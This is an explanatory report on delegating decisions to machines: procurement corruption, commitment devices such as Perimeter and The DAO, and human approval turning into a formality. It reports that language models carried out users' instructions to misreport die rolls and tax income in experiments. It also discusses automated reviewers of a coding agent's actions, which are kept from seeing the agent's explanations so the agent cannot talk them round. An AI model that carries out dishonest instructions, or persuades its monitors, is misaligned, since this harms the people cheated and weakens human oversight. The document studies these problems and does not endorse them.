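Even unbiased scoring software cannot prevent corruption that happens before the bids are compared. If a gang frightens every honest company into withdrawing, the software will compare the remaining bids and give the contract to the gang's company. If officials have inflated the value of the contract before inviting bids, even a fair competition may waste public money. Prosecutors allege both threats and inflated contract values at AKSHI.

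### Cheating through a machine

People who control a machine can also cheat for their own benefit without being bribed. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments to test whether delegation makes this more likely. They began with a standard test of honesty, in which participants saw ten die rolls and had to report each result. Participants earned one US cent per point reported, so reporting a 6 earned them six cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and a person who always reported a 6 earned 60.

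In the first study, with 597 participants, some people reported the rolls themselves and the others had to instruct a simple program to report for them. In the second study, with 801 participants, people offered the program could choose whether to use it, and about half did. Honesty depended heavily on how people gave their instructions, and the results were very similar in both studies.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
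|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Rules | Stated what the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the fact that many people give up dishonest gains to avoid looking dishonest, to others or to themselves. Participants who wrote rules had to tell the program explicitly to lie, for example by reporting a 1 as a 6. Those who turned the dial toward profit could leave the program to work out which numbers to change, so they stated nothing false and could think of their choice as a preference for profit.

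The explanation doesn't account for why honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which leave little room for excuses. The researchers had not expected this, and it suggests that delegating may weaken honesty somewhat even without vagueness. The 15 per cent figure depends on how the researchers counted. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

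In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model, so they could hint at cheating without asking for it outright. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. Perhaps people find it harder to ignore the purpose of a request when they write it in words than when they turn a dial.

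Human and AI agents differed much more in how they behaved than in the requests they received. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as human agents and paid them for following their instructions. Both kinds of agent nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat fully by reporting a 6 every time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98 per cent of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79 per cent. Many of the human agents refused and reported honestly, although it cost them money. The difference remained when the researchers secretly gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other.

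A fourth study used a tax task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. This time people did request slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent. The models complied with dishonest requests less often than in the dice task, but they still complied with about 60 per cent of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of fully dishonest requests.

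Köbis and colleagues then tested guardrails, short messages that discouraged dishonesty. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Another was a reminder that inaccurate reports of the die roll are dishonest, and a third read, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each message either in the system prompt, where a developer sets a model's general behaviour, or at the end of the user's instructions.

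In the dice task, all six combinations made GPT-4 refuse most of the time. The other three models still usually cheated under five of the six, and became mostly honest only when the explicit prohibition came at the end of the user's instructions. That method was also the most effective in the tax task, but milder messages at the end of the instructions usually worked there too, except with Llama. Relying on explicit prohibitions makes it harder to make many systems honest at once, because a developer would have to write a specific one for each kind of cheating, whereas one general message could be used for every task.

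All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. The experiments involved tiny sums and no bribes, and the participants were Americans recruited online who could not conspire with one another. The experiments do suggest that a machine without greed may also lack the scruples that lead some people to refuse a dishonest order, a possibility that Rama's argument leaves out. A minister who wants to rig a tender may only have to give software the right instruction, rather than find a human official who will go along with it and keep quiet.

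The instruction could be vague. A minister might tell a procurement system to favour "reliable national partners" without mentioning that a cousin's company fits that description best. If the company won the contract, the minister could blame the system's judgment.

A buyer of software might not even need to tell it to cheat. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing how different agents had reported earlier die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A corrupt ministry could likewise test several systems on old tenders and buy the one that favours its friends.

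### Keeping the rules and the records honest

Software still has advantages over a corruptible official. A fixed rule gives the same score to the same bid whoever submits it, so a clerk cannot quietly make an exception for a friend. If the government publishes the rule and commits to it before companies bid, it cannot adjust the weights once it knows who the bidders are. Companies can then check their scores and complain about errors.

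Software can also keep a better record than a committee that meets in private. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. An instruction to a program can stay in a log, whereas a minister's hint to an official over lunch may leave no record. Auditors can also rerun a decision made by software, which they can't do with an official who remembers the first decision. For example, they could enter last year's bids again with the companies' names swapped and see whether the scores change.

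The test would reveal a program that favours a company by name, but not criteria that fit only one company, since those would produce the same result whatever the companies were called. To find that kind of favouritism, auditors would need to ask why each criterion is there and who proposed it. They would also need the exact version of the software and the data used for the decision. The people under suspicion can edit the log if they keep the only copy.

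An honest system therefore needs auditors who do not answer to its operators, and a record that the operators cannot change. It also needs separation of duties, so that no one person can rewrite the criteria, alter the data and update the software. If officials can take a tender out of the system, they should have to record who did so and why, because otherwise they may remove the most valuable contracts first. Given Köbis and colleagues' results, a procurement office should also have to state its rules explicitly, and should not be able to give the software a broad goal and accept whatever comes out.

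Meeting these conditions costs money, and some of them work equally well without AI. A ministry could publish its criteria, record its reasons and let outsiders audit both while human officials still choose the winners. Software makes it easier to apply rules consistently and repeat decisions, but the government still decides whether to publish them.

In Albania, independence from the operators would be the hardest condition to meet. AKSHI oversees Diella and reports directly to Rama, whose government also awards contracts. If the accusations are true, it took outside investigators to expose the rigging of AKSHI's tenders. SPAK, the special prosecution unit, was created in 2019 as part of anti-corruption reforms that began well before Diella. Koha cites a November 2025 report by European Union officials that credits the unit with "positive results in combating high-level corruption".

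## Delegating to bind oneself in advance

People who are honest and well informed today may still expect fear, temptation or pressure to make them decide badly later. One remedy is commitment, which means removing their own later options to make sure they keep a promise, follow a rule or carry out a threat. For example, a saver might put money into an account that stays locked until December. Delegating a decision to a machine can also remove later options, which gives people another reason to do it.

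### Ulysses and the Sirens

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, built a theory of commitment around this story. As Verbeek (2007) explains it, a person commits herself in Elster's sense when she acts now to reduce her later options. Elster doubted that people can choose against their own preferences. If he was right, Ulysses had to make following the song impossible, because once he heard it he would have preferred to follow it, even if he had firmly resolved not to.

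Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Circe had warned him about the Sirens' song, so they had good reason to trust the Ulysses who had ordered them to tie him to the mast. But if he had seen a rock ahead while he was tied there, he would have shouted just as loudly, and the ropes would still have held him.

Elster later doubted that the story of Ulysses fits politics. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) repeats a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. A government that hands a decision to a machine to bind itself may likewise be binding its successors, who never agreed to it.

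### Credible threats

The economist Thomas Schelling studied commitment as a way to influence other people. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he traces his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* to the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

One of the book's examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather sell for $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets his price. But if the seller had made a similar bet never to accept less than $18,000, they would both be left without a deal. The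 tactic also fails if the seller never hears of the buyer's bet.

Nuclear threats have a similar problem. A country that has already suffered a devastating attack gains little by destroying the attacker, so an enemy might not believe that it would retaliate. In 1960 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme solution, which Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) describes as a computer linked to bombs that could destroy the Earth. The computer would automatically set off the bombs if anyone attacked the United States, and nobody could stop it. Kahn used the idea to show how absurd it was to treat nuclear war as automatic and unstoppable, and was not recommending that anyone build the machine.

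### Rules against discretion

Economists long debated whether governments should follow fixed rules or decide each case as it comes. According to Fischer (1988), discretion seemed clearly better until 1977, because a government with discretion could always follow the rule when that was the best policy.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a government can choose sensibly at each step and still end up with a result it wanted to avoid. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and says it will build no dams there. If people build houses there anyway, the best policy is then to protect them with dams. People can foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams.

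Their argument also applies to inflation. Surprise inflation can reduce unemployment for a while, but inflation that people expect does not. Suppose that each percentage point of surprise is worth 4 units to the government, and that inflation of *x* per cent does *x*²/2 units of harm. If people expect inflation of *e* per cent, the net benefit is

4(*x* − *e*) − *x*²/2

This is largest at *x* = 4, whatever people expect. If people believed a promise of zero inflation, breaking it would bring a net gain of 8 units. But they can do the same calculation, so they expect 4 per cent inflation and get it. The country then suffers 8 units of harm with no gain from surprise. A government that could not break its promise would have no inflation and no loss.

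Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this was surprising because the problem arises even in a society of identical households with no conflicting goals. Older arguments for rules had assumed that something was wrong with the policymakers. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* mentions Milton Friedman's argument that policymakers have imperfect information and tools, and a later argument that they create inflation to get revenue from printing money. These resemble the arguments for delegating to avoid error and to avoid corruption. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to a competent and honest government.

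### Why a machine binds, and what it costs

UC San Diego's lecture outline *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* lists delegation next to burning bridges as a way to reduce one's freedom of action. Delegating to a person is often a weak commitment, because the person may take pity, lose their nerve or accept new orders from an employer who has had second thoughts. A simple program does none of these things, and it can act before anyone has time to reconsider. Its owner can also publish the code so that others know what it will do.

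These advantages disappear if the owner can switch the program off at will. Suppose a company wants to assure its suppliers of prompt payment, so it has software pay every invoice on its due date. If the treasurer can suspend payments whenever cash is short, the suppliers still have to trust the treasurer. Removing that power lets the suppliers rely on the software, but it also leaves the treasurer unable to stop payments to a fraudster.

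Human oversight requires the ability to stop or reverse a machine in time, and a strict commitment removes that ability. This makes commitment different from the other reasons for delegating. A hospital that uses software to avoid mistakes can keep an override for emergencies and still get most of the benefit, but a commitment does not bind its maker if the maker can override it at will.

A language model can respond to reasons and make an exception when something unexpected happens. But an owner who can persuade it with a true story about an emergency can also try a false one, so a model that is better at making exceptions is also more like the human agent it replaced.

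### When binding pays

Let *t* be the chance of a temptation to abandon the plan and *Y* the loss from yielding to it. Let *u* be the chance of an unforeseen case in which the plan is wrong, and *R* the loss from being unable to respond. Binding oneself completely pays if

*tY* > *uR*

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of temptation and yielding would mean a loss of 10 units, so the expected loss without a commitment is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If there is a 2 per cent chance of an unforeseen case in which the commitment would lead to a loss of 100 units, the expected loss with a commitment is 0.02 × 100 = 2, and binding is the better choice. If the loss in the unforeseen case would be 1,000 units, the expected loss rises to 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and binding is the worse choice. The two examples differ only in the size of the loss in the unforeseen case, which tends to grow as people give a machine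 more authority.

With a loss of 1,000, binding is worthwhile only if *u*, the chance of an unforeseen case, is below 0.3 per cent. It is hard to be confident that *u* is that low, because it covers only the cases that nobody thought of. Anyone who could describe a case in advance would write an exception for it into the rule.

The inequality also assumes that people who are free to choose always yield to temptation and always respond well to surprises, so it underestimates their self-control and overestimates how well they adapt. It also leaves out how the freedom to yield affects what other people expect. In Kydland and Prescott's example, the country suffers inflation because people expect the government to yield. For threats and promises, *Y* should therefore include whatever is lost when nobody believes them.

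### Perimeter

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders feared "decapitation", a nuclear strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation, as the journalist David Hoffman explained in an interview on Daily Kos (2009). The United States had dealt with the same danger by giving some generals and admirals authority to launch under certain conditions. Blair (2014) writes that this was unacceptable in the centralised political culture of the Soviet Union, which instead automated retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand".

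Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, had brought the system to public attention two decades earlier in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). He based his description on interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, sends a message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the missiles' unlock codes and allows the station to operate by itself. If the station's sensors then detect nuclear explosions nearby and a break in communications with the general staff, it transmits a launch order to special command rockets. These fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and relay the order to the nuclear missiles, which launch without help from their local crews. Blair says the Soviets tested this sequence in November 1984 with one command rocket and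 one missile.

People therefore had to decide to turn the system on. Accounts differ about what people did after that. In Blair's, a small team at the station carries out mechanical procedures and everything else is automatic. In Hoffman's, three or four duty officers in a bunker work through a checklist of three conditions: the leadership has given permission in advance, contact with it has been lost, and nuclear weapons have exploded. If all three hold, the officers launch the command rockets. In Hoffman's version the officers could refuse, although they would have no one to consult and orders to follow the list.

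Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a fully automatic trigger ever existed. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, collected their testimony for the Pentagon. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that the system was in place and that nobody needed to push a button. But Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his team had designed the trigger, and that the head of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, cite another general who said the Soviets had stopped work on automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable, but also note that several of the officials said the Soviets did deploy one, for use only in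 a crisis. These men were recalling secret work years later, and the interviews cannot settle the matter.

The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, and by Schelling's reasoning a secret commitment cannot deter anyone. It may have been more useful for restraining the Soviet leaders themselves. The analyst Pavel Podvig, on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), describes a "preliminary command" that they could issue when radar or satellites reported an attack. The command allowed a launch only after confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, so a false warning would not cause one. Leaders who could rely on retaliation after their deaths did not have to decide within minutes whether a warning was real.

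This benefit depends on whether the Soviets would really have waited for explosions before launching. Podvig relies on handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, a Soviet arms official, who wrote that they would. Korobushin said the Soviets' main objective was to be able to launch as soon as they detected enemy missiles, and Blair also believes they adopted a policy of launching on warning. If Korobushin and Blair are right, false alarms remained a danger, and Perimeter added another way for things to go wrong. RAND, an American research organisation, treats a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war with Russia.

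When an interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set the system off, he answered that it was switched on only during a crisis. That reduces the time in which an accident can happen, but Blair thought that the risk of an accidental launch was greater in a crisis. Since *R* is many millions of lives here, even a tiny chance of error could outweigh the benefit of more certain retaliation.

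The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, says its capabilities are unknown. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each hold a briefcase, and an ordinary Russian launch needs codes from at least two of the three.

### The DAO

Investors in The DAO did not want to trust fund managers, so they also used a machine to bind people. The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund launched in 2016 on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep in identical copies). People bought shares with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to fund. A program on the blockchain, called a "smart contract", held the ether and paid it out. No manager could steal the money, and no single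 person could change the program.

The program paid out withdrawals before it updated the balance. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares this flaw to an ATM that checks a customer's balance and hands over the cash before deducting the amount. In June 2016 someone used the flaw to make repeated withdrawals and drained about $60 million worth of ether. The program carried out every withdrawal as its code specified, so the attacker did not need to steal a password or alter the program. The investors had not intended to allow these withdrawals, but they had bound themselves to the code.

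No bank could freeze the account to stop the withdrawals, and changing the program required a vote of the investors, which would have taken far longer than the theft. Volunteers saved much of the remaining ether only by using the same flaw to take it out first. The Ethereum community was also lucky that the attacker's ether had gone into a linked fund whose rules prevented anyone from spending it for several weeks.

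During those weeks, the community argued about whether to reverse the theft. The attacker had taken around 4 per cent of Ethereum's total value, then only about $1.5 billion, which was enough to threaten the whole system. On 20 July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers switched to new software that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. Such a change is called a hard fork, because anyone who keeps the old software ends up with a different record.

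Critics thought the fork broke the promise that had made Ethereum worth using. According to Fortune (2016), they were especially troubled that influential supporters of the fork had put their own money into The DAO and stood to get it back. Some critics kept running the old blockchain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed. By September 2016 it had a market value of $119 million, and the thief reportedly still controlled about 5 per cent of its tokens.

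The DAO's investors did have an override, though they had not designed it. It worked only because most of the community agreed to use it, and someone who lost $10,000 to a faulty program could hardly expect the same help. The investors had chosen code to avoid trusting managers, but they got their money back through the judgment of people they had never appointed. The rescue also weakened later commitments on Ethereum, since people now knew that the community could undo a transaction if enough of its members wanted to.

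### Partial commitments

Most commitments don't have to be all or nothing. A good override is hard to use for yielding to temptation and easy to use in an emergency. Let *a* be the share of temptations in which people manage to use the override, and *b* the share of emergencies in which they do. The expected loss is then

*atY* + (1 − *b*)*uR*

*a* and *b* are both 1 with no commitment and both 0 with a complete commitment. An override that worked equally often in emergencies and temptations would never beat the better of these two extremes, because its expected loss would lie between theirs. An override is therefore worth having only if it works more often in emergencies than in temptations.

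One way to do this is to require several people to agree to an override. In the example with a possible loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss was 3 without a commitment and 20 with a complete one. Suppose five people hold keys to an override, and any three together can use it. Each would give in to 30 per cent of temptations and recognise 90 per cent of emergencies, independently of the others. At least three would then agree in about 16 per cent of temptations and 99 per cent of emergencies, which reduces the expected loss to about 0.7.

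Requiring all five to agree would be much worse. It would block nearly every temptation, but also about 41 per cent of the responses to emergencies, for an expected loss of about 8.2. Independence matters just as much. If the five always reacted alike, because they shared the same fears or had the same boss, they would be no better than one person with one key, and the expected loss would be 2.9, hardly better than with no commitment.

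A delay can also separate the two situations if the temptation passes before the emergency becomes serious. A saver who must wait 30 days to withdraw money will probably lose interest in an impulsive purchase but can still pay for a repair that isn't urgent. The same delay would be useless against a thief who can empty the account in an hour. In The DAO, voting was too slow to stop the theft, but the hold on the attacker's ether left time to reverse it.

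An expiry date makes a commitment end unless people renew it. If the chance of an unforeseen case is 2 per cent a year, a ten-year commitment has about an 18 per cent chance of meeting at least one. A yearly expiry date gives people a chance each year to correct the rule. But everyone also knows when the commitment will end. A government that promised low inflation for one year would reassure nobody about the next, and an opponent facing a threat that lasts until December may wait until January.

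Designers can combine these devices and give different people different powers. The DAO could have let any one of several trustees pause withdrawals for a week, with no power to spend the money and no way to extend the pause without a vote. A dishonest trustee could then have delayed withdrawals but not stolen anything. A pause works for a fund because waiting a week usually does little harm. But anyone with the power to pause Perimeter could have prevented the retaliation it was built to guarantee.

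## How human approval becomes a formality

The power to override an AI system is useful only if the people who hold it pay attention. A formal requirement for human approval can stay unchanged for years while the approver gradually stops checking anything.

### From checking to clicking

Suppose the clerk from the invoice example approves 100 payments a day, and the software gets one in 1,000 wrong. At first the clerk compares every invoice with the order and the delivery note, and finds an error about once every two weeks. If the software improves to one error in 10,000, the clerk finds only two or three errors a year by doing the same checks.

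By then the clerk has little reason to keep checking. On nearly every day, all 100 payments are correct whether or not the clerk checks them. Careful checking takes longer, and a supplier will complain within days if the clerk holds up a good payment, whereas an overlooked error may come to light months later or never. The clerk learns that approving is safe and stops looking closely.

The clerk also starts to rely on the software's description of its own work. A line such as "matches order, bank details verified" is quicker to read than three documents and is nearly always true. But a fault that makes the software pick the wrong bank account may also make it report that the account is verified. A clerk who reads only that line is checking only whether the payment sounds right. Eventually the clerk presses the button out of habit, although the company's records still show that a person approved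 every payment.

This decline involves two weaknesses. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from constant harmless requests, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A clerk who approves one payment a week is unlikely to suffer from approval fatigue, but might still believe the software over a delivery note that contradicts it. Asking people for fewer approvals should therefore reduce fatigue, but may not reduce automation bias.

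In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some of the students had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told them that the gauges, which they could see throughout, were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When a gauge needed attention but the aid didn't announce it, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

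*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), based partly on interviews with 14 experts, describes a similar decline in organisations that use AI agents. As agents prove useful, the people overseeing them review their output less critically and lose track of what the agents have already done. They end up handing over authority without intending to. This is expert opinion and does not measure how much people miss, but data from a widely used coding agent give some idea.

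### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, made by the American AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on its user's computer. For a long time, by default, it asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. Anthropic does not explain the difference, so it may come from a change in how the company counted.

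A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 99.9 per cent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer who looks only for danger will approve 99.9 per cent of them. Anthropic suspects carelessness partly because users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans for whole tasks, which shows they were willing to say no.

Reviewing a plan is quite different from reviewing a command, though. Users reviewing a plan decide whether it matches what they want, which they know better than anyone, and they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. To review a command, they have to spot a technical danger in a line of code, often in the middle of other work and after dozens of similar requests that day. The comparison suggests that people use their judgment when a question seems worth the effort, but it cannot show how many dangerous commands they approve.

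Many users had also found ways to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. For example, a user might allow every command that starts Python, a programming language in which an agent can write a program for nearly any task. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, which left no human check at all.

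### The trial with planted commands

Measuring how many dangerous commands people catch requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

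The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, the rate used earlier for the clerk who checks invoices. An automated reviewer, itself an AI model, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published totals also reveal how often the two agreed:

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6 per cent), compared with 937 (89.0 per cent) for the reviewer alone. People who miss a lot can still be a useful second check if they catch what the machine misses, but here the testers caught only 6 of its 116 misses.

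Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but fatigue within the session cannot be the main reason testers did poorly, since they missed about 83 per cent of the commands even when they were fresh. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work. Others may not have recognised the danger, in which case rest and shorter sessions would not help.

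Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. It is also impossible to tell whether about one tester in seven was reliably careful or every tester was careful about one time in seven. If some people are reliably careful, employers would want to find them and keep them as reviewers, much like the minority of bail judges who beat the algorithm.

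The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they would have lost nothing by deleting a database. People may be more careful with their own projects. But people also often try harder than usual when they know they are being evaluated, so the study could either understate or overstate how careful people normally are.

Anthropic also sells the product that the trial favours. It reports that business customers who use the automated reviewer complete about 25 per cent more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. An outside company recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic's summary does not include the commands. If they closely resembled the kinds of action the reviewer is instructed to block, the reviewer had an advantage it would not always have in real work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the reviewer is better than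 constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, particularly about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

Even if people working on their own projects caught three times as much as the testers' 13.6 per cent, they would catch only about 41 per cent, still far below 89 per cent.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. The company had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The company then counted actions that the user had not explicitly asked for and that were about as serious as deleting records from a live database. Such actions appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer.

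These users were not randomly assigned to an arrangement, so those who chose the automated reviewer may have had different tasks or more experience. The percentages also leave out how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session. Suppose they flagged 10 of every 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 30 of every 1,000 with the reviewer. Then 0.63 per 1,000 sessions would be harmful with manual approval and 0.72 with the reviewer, making the reviewer look slightly worse. The real flagging rates may be very different, but without them the comparison cannot show which arrangement is safer.

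### A machine takes over the approving

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated reviewer, called "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users had already delegated the work to one automated system, and under the new default they also delegate the approval of each step to another. They can still switch back to approving each action themselves.

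According to Anthropic's March account, the reviewer does not check when the agent reads files or edits those inside the user's project. For riskier actions, such as running most commands or contacting outside services, a quick filter flags those that look suspicious, and the model reasons at length only about the flagged ones. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

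The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed to a deletion. In Anthropic's tests, a version that also saw the agent's messages and the results of its commands was worse at catching actions the user had not authorised. A clerk who relies on the software's summary has the same weakness, which a company could reduce by showing the clerk the invoice and the bank details before any recommendation.

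The new arrangement may also make the remaining human decisions more meaningful. Approval fatigue develops when almost every request is harmless, but someone who hears from the system only after it has blocked several actions has good reason to think something is wrong. This benefit depends on the reviewer noticing the danger. The reviewer misses some dangerous actions, so it cannot be the only safeguard.

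Whether the change makes a particular user safer depends on what that user did before. Any competent reviewer is an improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards switching them off. Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every command carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The trial's figure of 13.6 per cent is an average for a large group of testers. A bank with a few well-trained reviewers might do much better, but it would have to test them to find out.

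In October Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps on the same plans. The company's published data on dangerous commands come from Claude Code and are only a rough guide to other work, because programmers can often restore an earlier version of their files, but users cannot unsend an email that an agent has sent.

### Supervising by interruption

Some users who stop approving each action continue to supervise in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study published in February, before auto mode existed, found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent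 for users with about ten sessions. (A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee Claude, from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, regulators should not require approval of every action, because that would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

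There is a good case for this interpretation. A manager who approves every sentence an employee writes is probably supervising worse than one who reads the draft and sends it back. If users had stopped caring, they would probably interrupt less.

But more interruptions do not necessarily mean more attention. Users who have turned off approval requests can object only by interrupting, so some of the additional interruptions may replace refusals they would otherwise have made. Anthropic adds that experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings pushed new users towards approving each action. The study also does not follow a fixed group of people from their first session to their 750th. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it, which would make the experienced group more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

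Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 user interruptions by cause. Users interrupted most often, in 32 per cent of cases, to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have prevented one. Users were evidently paying attention to whether the work was going well, but the study did not plant dangerous commands, such as one that sent a password to a stranger, to test whether users would notice them.

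Interrupting also works only if the person can react before the mistake is complete. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and a deletion can take a fraction of a second. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long. A user who comes back after 45 minutes can correct a badly designed program but may be unable to recover a deleted one.

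In agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were less involved in harder tasks. Claude judged that people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. The true figures may be lower, since Claude sometimes counted people as involved when they were not. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this means the AI increasingly decides when a person checks its work.

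The experienced users were probably not negligent on the whole. Software is unusually well suited to supervision by watching and interrupting, because people can test a program before anyone depends on it and compare it with the previous version. This kind of supervision works reasonably well for catching visible, reversible mistakes, but poorly for a single irreversible action, which someone has to stop before it happens.

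### Twenty seconds for a target

In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The report, published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said that in the war's first weeks the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

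This officer, whom the report calls B., said in a passage reprinted by the news site Common Dreams that officers at first checked the machine for errors, but "at some point we relied on the automatic system". He handled dozens of targets a day and felt he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The bombing still depended on a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians, so the 20 seconds covered only whether the man was a legitimate target.

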